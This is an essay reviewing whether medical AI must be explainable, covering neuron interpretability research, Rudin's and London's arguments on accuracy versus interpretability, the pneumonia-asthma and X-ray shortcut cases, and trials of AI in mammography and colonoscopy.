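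In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) went further, arguing that only the human mind is a black box. Vannacci reasoned that people built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text, whereas nobody fully understands what generates human thought. The letter was a reply to an article that credited language models with human-level intelligence, not to Pande. Vannacci also conceded that the models' complexity makes it hard to retrace how they produce an output, which is the main problem in medicine. Knowing that a chatbot predicts text doesn't explain why it diagnosed Chediak-Higashi, just as knowing that brain cells exchange chemical signals doesn't explain why the doctor made the same diagnosis.

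Researchers have recently become more optimistic about understanding the parts of a network. A neuron is a small unit of the network that combines its inputs into a single number. For years, many researchers thought that a typical neuron mixed unrelated concepts, which would make it nearly useless for explaining what the network does. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly wrong. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, and estimated that in the open model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of cases have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the new view a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

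Two other sets of results support the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that they contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect is easy to describe even though the topics are unrelated.

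Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in another open model. A separate AI model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. That is an easy comparison, and some neurons still had mixed roles. Pande predicts that people will need AI to understand AI, which raises the problem of whether to trust the AI's explanations. The test partly answers this problem, because researchers can check a description by measuring whether the neuron fires as predicted.

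Someone might know what each active neuron in a model does and still be unable to say how so many of them together led to one diagnosis. Tigges and colleagues could switch off roughly the weakest 92% of the neuron activity they studied with only a modest loss of performance, but that still left hundreds of active neurons in each layer for every piece of text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

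Shone and Dunlap had a similar problem with facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses mainly on fully understanding a network's mechanisms. Lindsey said it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety soon, such as finding the causes of particular unwanted behavior. This goal is more modest and closer to what a hospital would need after a wrong diagnosis.

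Most of this research concerns language models, whereas many diagnostic systems work directly on images or biological measurements. A language model could translate their internal workings into words, but someone would then have to check the translation, as The New York Times' *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem* points out. In some cases, researchers could check it with biological tests. Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, published a study in January 2026 on using interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Researchers can measure a proposed biomarker in new patients without trusting the model that suggested it, much as a biochemist could test the asparagine that Pande's group found in its protein network.

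## Can good results make up for missing explanations?

The clinic with the sore-throat network could stop asking how it works and check only whether patients do better. The interpretability-versus-performance debate is about whether that is enough. Participants disagree on whether understandable models must be less accurate and, if so, whether understanding or accuracy matters more. Pande took a side, but most of the philosophers, doctors and computer scientists involved respond to one another and do not cite him.

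### Treatments nobody can explain

In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London made a more careful case than Pande's for putting accuracy first. Doctors use some drugs because patients get better, even when they can't fully explain how the drugs work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods.

London also argued that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting more cancer than the control group.

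London therefore wanted hospitals to rely on **clinical validation**, which means testing whether a tool works on patients, even if nobody knows how it works. If an opaque model finds more disease than a simple one, choosing the simple one could lead to deaths. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote but disagree with London's description of a blanket preference for simpler models as "a lethal prejudice".

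The comparison with drugs is imperfect because lithium is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner. London partly allowed for this by recommending that hospitals use a model only for tasks it has been tested on, and that they keep rechecking its accuracy.

A doctor who prescribes lithium can explain why she thinks her patient has bipolar disorder, even if she can't explain how the drug works. If the diagnosis comes from an opaque AI, she may not be able to explain that either. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argued that patients need such explanations to choose a treatment and to persevere with it through side effects. Chan would still allow black boxes for patients in desperate situations, or when the doctor can confirm the suggestion herself, as a writer can with a spellchecker's.

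### Are black boxes necessary?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubts that hospitals have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called the trade-off a myth and wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and a secret formula, but a list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. But COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps the formula secret, and Rudin thinks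 people could understand it if they saw it. The example shows that courts don't need COMPAS's secret formula, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network.

A 2018 credit-scoring contest offers better evidence. The organizers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on a loan, and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead. It won a prize, and she reported no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

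Such models can look as if someone made them up over lunch, but finding a good one takes a lot of computing. For the three-rule list, an algorithm looked for the set of rules with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Rudin suspects that accurate simple models exist in many fields because a limited dataset often allows many different models to perform about equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given disease.

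Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests, whereas a single pixel in a scan means very little. For images, Rudin's group built a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might identify a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs. The network uses these comparisons to reach its answer, so they are not a post hoc explanation. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. However, a person can see which parts matched without knowing why the network rated them as similar. Success at identifying birds also doesn't show that the method would work for diagnosing cancer.

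Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, agreed with Rudin about simple patient records but thought complex models could keep an advantage on images and genetic data. Language is even harder for simple models, and it's hard to imagine a points score that could interview a patient, though Rudin was writing four years before ChatGPT.

Rudin proposed that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. A hospital could then see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

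### When doctors ignore an accurate model

Even if the opaque model is more accurate, a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard made this their main reply to London. They pointed to research on algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts in the subject and people who find the algorithm opaque are especially prone to it.

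Suppose 1,000 patients have a treatable disease and an opaque model flags 900 of them. If doctors act on only 80% of those flags, 720 patients get treatment. Now suppose an interpretable model flags only 870, but doctors act on 95% of its flags. About 827 patients get treatment, over 100 more than with the more accurate model.

Better accuracy alone could not reverse this result. If the opaque model flagged all 1,000 patients and doctors still acted on 80% of its flags, only 800 would get treatment. More patients would get treatment with the opaque model than with the interpretable one if doctors trusted it enough to act on about 92% of its flags, or if they acted on fewer than about 83% of the interpretable model's flags.

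The example leaves out healthy patients. If each model also flagged 500 of them and doctors acted on those flags at the same rates as in the example, the interpretable model would lead to 475 unnecessary treatments and the opaque one to 400. If the treatment were dangerous, the 75 extra unnecessary treatments might outweigh the interpretable model's benefit, unless seeing its reasons helped doctors recognize false alarms. All these numbers are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own.

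A prediction can also be technically sound but not very useful. Nigam Shah of Stanford built an algorithm to identify newly admitted patients who were likely to die soon, so that doctors could consider them for palliative care. According to NPR's *How Can Doctors Be Sure A Self-Taught Computer Is Making The Right Diagnosis?*, a palliative care doctor there found the algorithm more confusing than helpful, because the patients closest to death aren't always the ones who most need that care. Explaining each prediction would not have solved this problem.

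### Explaining the black box afterwards

Babic and colleagues advised against requiring post hoc explanations, which a hospital might use to win doctors over to an accurate black-box model. A common method trains a simpler model to imitate the original model's outputs, but the simpler model may reach them in a different way. Doctors then gain what Babic and colleagues called "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the black box works. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation.

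Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices. They made an exception for decisions about fairness, such as which patients get scarce dialysis machines. They preferred an interpretable model for those decisions, even if it was somewhat less accurate, because people should know the rules in advance.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring replied in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) that an explanation can be useful without matching what the model did. They cited an experiment in which radiologists used AI to help look for lung lesions on X-rays. Those who also saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's output, and were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

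A hospital would want this result, but it doesn't always happen. The same paper mentions other experiments in which explanations made people rely too heavily on AI, or made people and AI perform worse together. Researchers should therefore test whether a particular heat map helps by showing it to some radiologists, withholding it from others and comparing their mistakes.

### Two models that learned the wrong patterns

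Pande wrote that AI diagnosis has a "direct connection to the data". Two well-known cases in medical AI show why that isn't always reassuring.

The first began in the mid-1990s, when researchers were trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a less accurate, rule-based system had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, as *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had followed a model that recommended treating these patients at home, the patients would have lost the care that was keeping them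 alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew ways to correct it but could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer interpretable model and data on 14,199 patients. The model works out a risk score by adding up a contribution from each feature, such as age, and from a few pairs of features:

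score = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and each *f* is a graph that a doctor can inspect or redraw. On 4,352 patients held back for testing, the model had an ROC score of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method. The model also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone looking at the asthma graph could find and fix it.

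London argued instead that the models in this case had correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake was to use that prediction to decide who needed care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, likewise called the unrepaired model correct for insurers but not for treatment decisions. Still, an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the danger, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A clinical trial might have revealed it by sending some asthma patients home, but reading the model's rule was much safer.

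The second case involves a shortcut, a pattern unrelated to the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The researchers trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its ROC score was 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

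About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, gave a score of 0.861. Another network could identify which source an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, helped by the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

To check whether the pneumonia network was using the hospital as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues varied how common pneumonia was in the training images from each place:

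| Pneumonia in training images (Mount Sinai / NIH) | ROC score, same hospitals | ROC score, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut. Rudin and NPR both repeat a popular version of the story, in which the network had learned to identify images from portable scanners. Zech and colleagues wrote only that a network could learn to do this.

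Testing at another hospital exposed this fault without anyone understanding the network. Such testing might not have exposed the asthma problem, since other hospitals probably also give asthma patients extra care. Zech and colleagues gave a similar example, a model that identifies collapsed lungs by detecting the chest tubes doctors use to treat them. That model could do well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

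Developers now look for such faults by testing models at several hospitals, comparing results across patient groups and monitoring the models in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 scans from five British screening services. The researchers found no systematic differences between demographic groups. When they then ran the AI at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to adjust the threshold for flagging a scan. Researchers can also look for shortcuts inside a network, but they still can't trace most diagnoses from start to finish.

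### Trials of algorithms

Berjon, replying directly to Pande, wanted people to treat black-box decisions as unacceptable where possible, but accepted that some systems might be valuable enough to use anyway. Berjon wrote that algorithms that affect people's lives "should be trialled no less thoroughly than drugs". Such testing would supply much of what Pande's brief remark about oversight lacks. It was not normal practice in 2021. Babic and colleagues noted that year that most medical AI devices had reached the American market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

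A Swedish breast screening study is a good example of such a trial. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI is a neural network that rates each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans rated 1 to 9 and two read those rated 10, with the AI's findings to help them.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, versus 73.8% for standard screening, without causing more false alarms. It also cut radiologists' reading by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

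Women were randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening, so the researchers can credit the AI-supported screening with the improvement. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often cancers that screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The results don't show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer, or how the AI would perform without radiologists.

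The trial also tested only version 1.7 of the software. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past scans, version 2.1 gave its highest rating to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version may well be better, but drugs don't change this much after their trials.

In a study Microsoft described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), its diagnostic system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

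These large differences support Pande's expectation that AI would outperform doctors at diagnosis. A simulation with a known answer is a fair way to compare diagnostic skill, but it can't show whether real patients would recover sooner. They might forget a symptom or refuse a test, and their doctor might not believe the AI.

### Doctors as supervisors

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist could look at the scan and judge whether the AI had found something. Pande's forecast that doctors will manage AI workers depends on their keeping this skill. Colonoscopy is a good place to check whether they do, because *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence that AI helps there and in breast screening. During a colonoscopy, the AI marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel.

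Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

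The doctors may have become used to waiting for the AI to point things out. But the researchers did not assign AI at random, so differences between the patients or other changes at the centers could also explain some of the drop. If AI did cause the drop, Pande's supervisors would gradually get worse at noticing what the AI misses. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring suggest making doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Hospitals could also schedule regular sessions without AI, although patients in those sessions would lose whatever benefit it brings.
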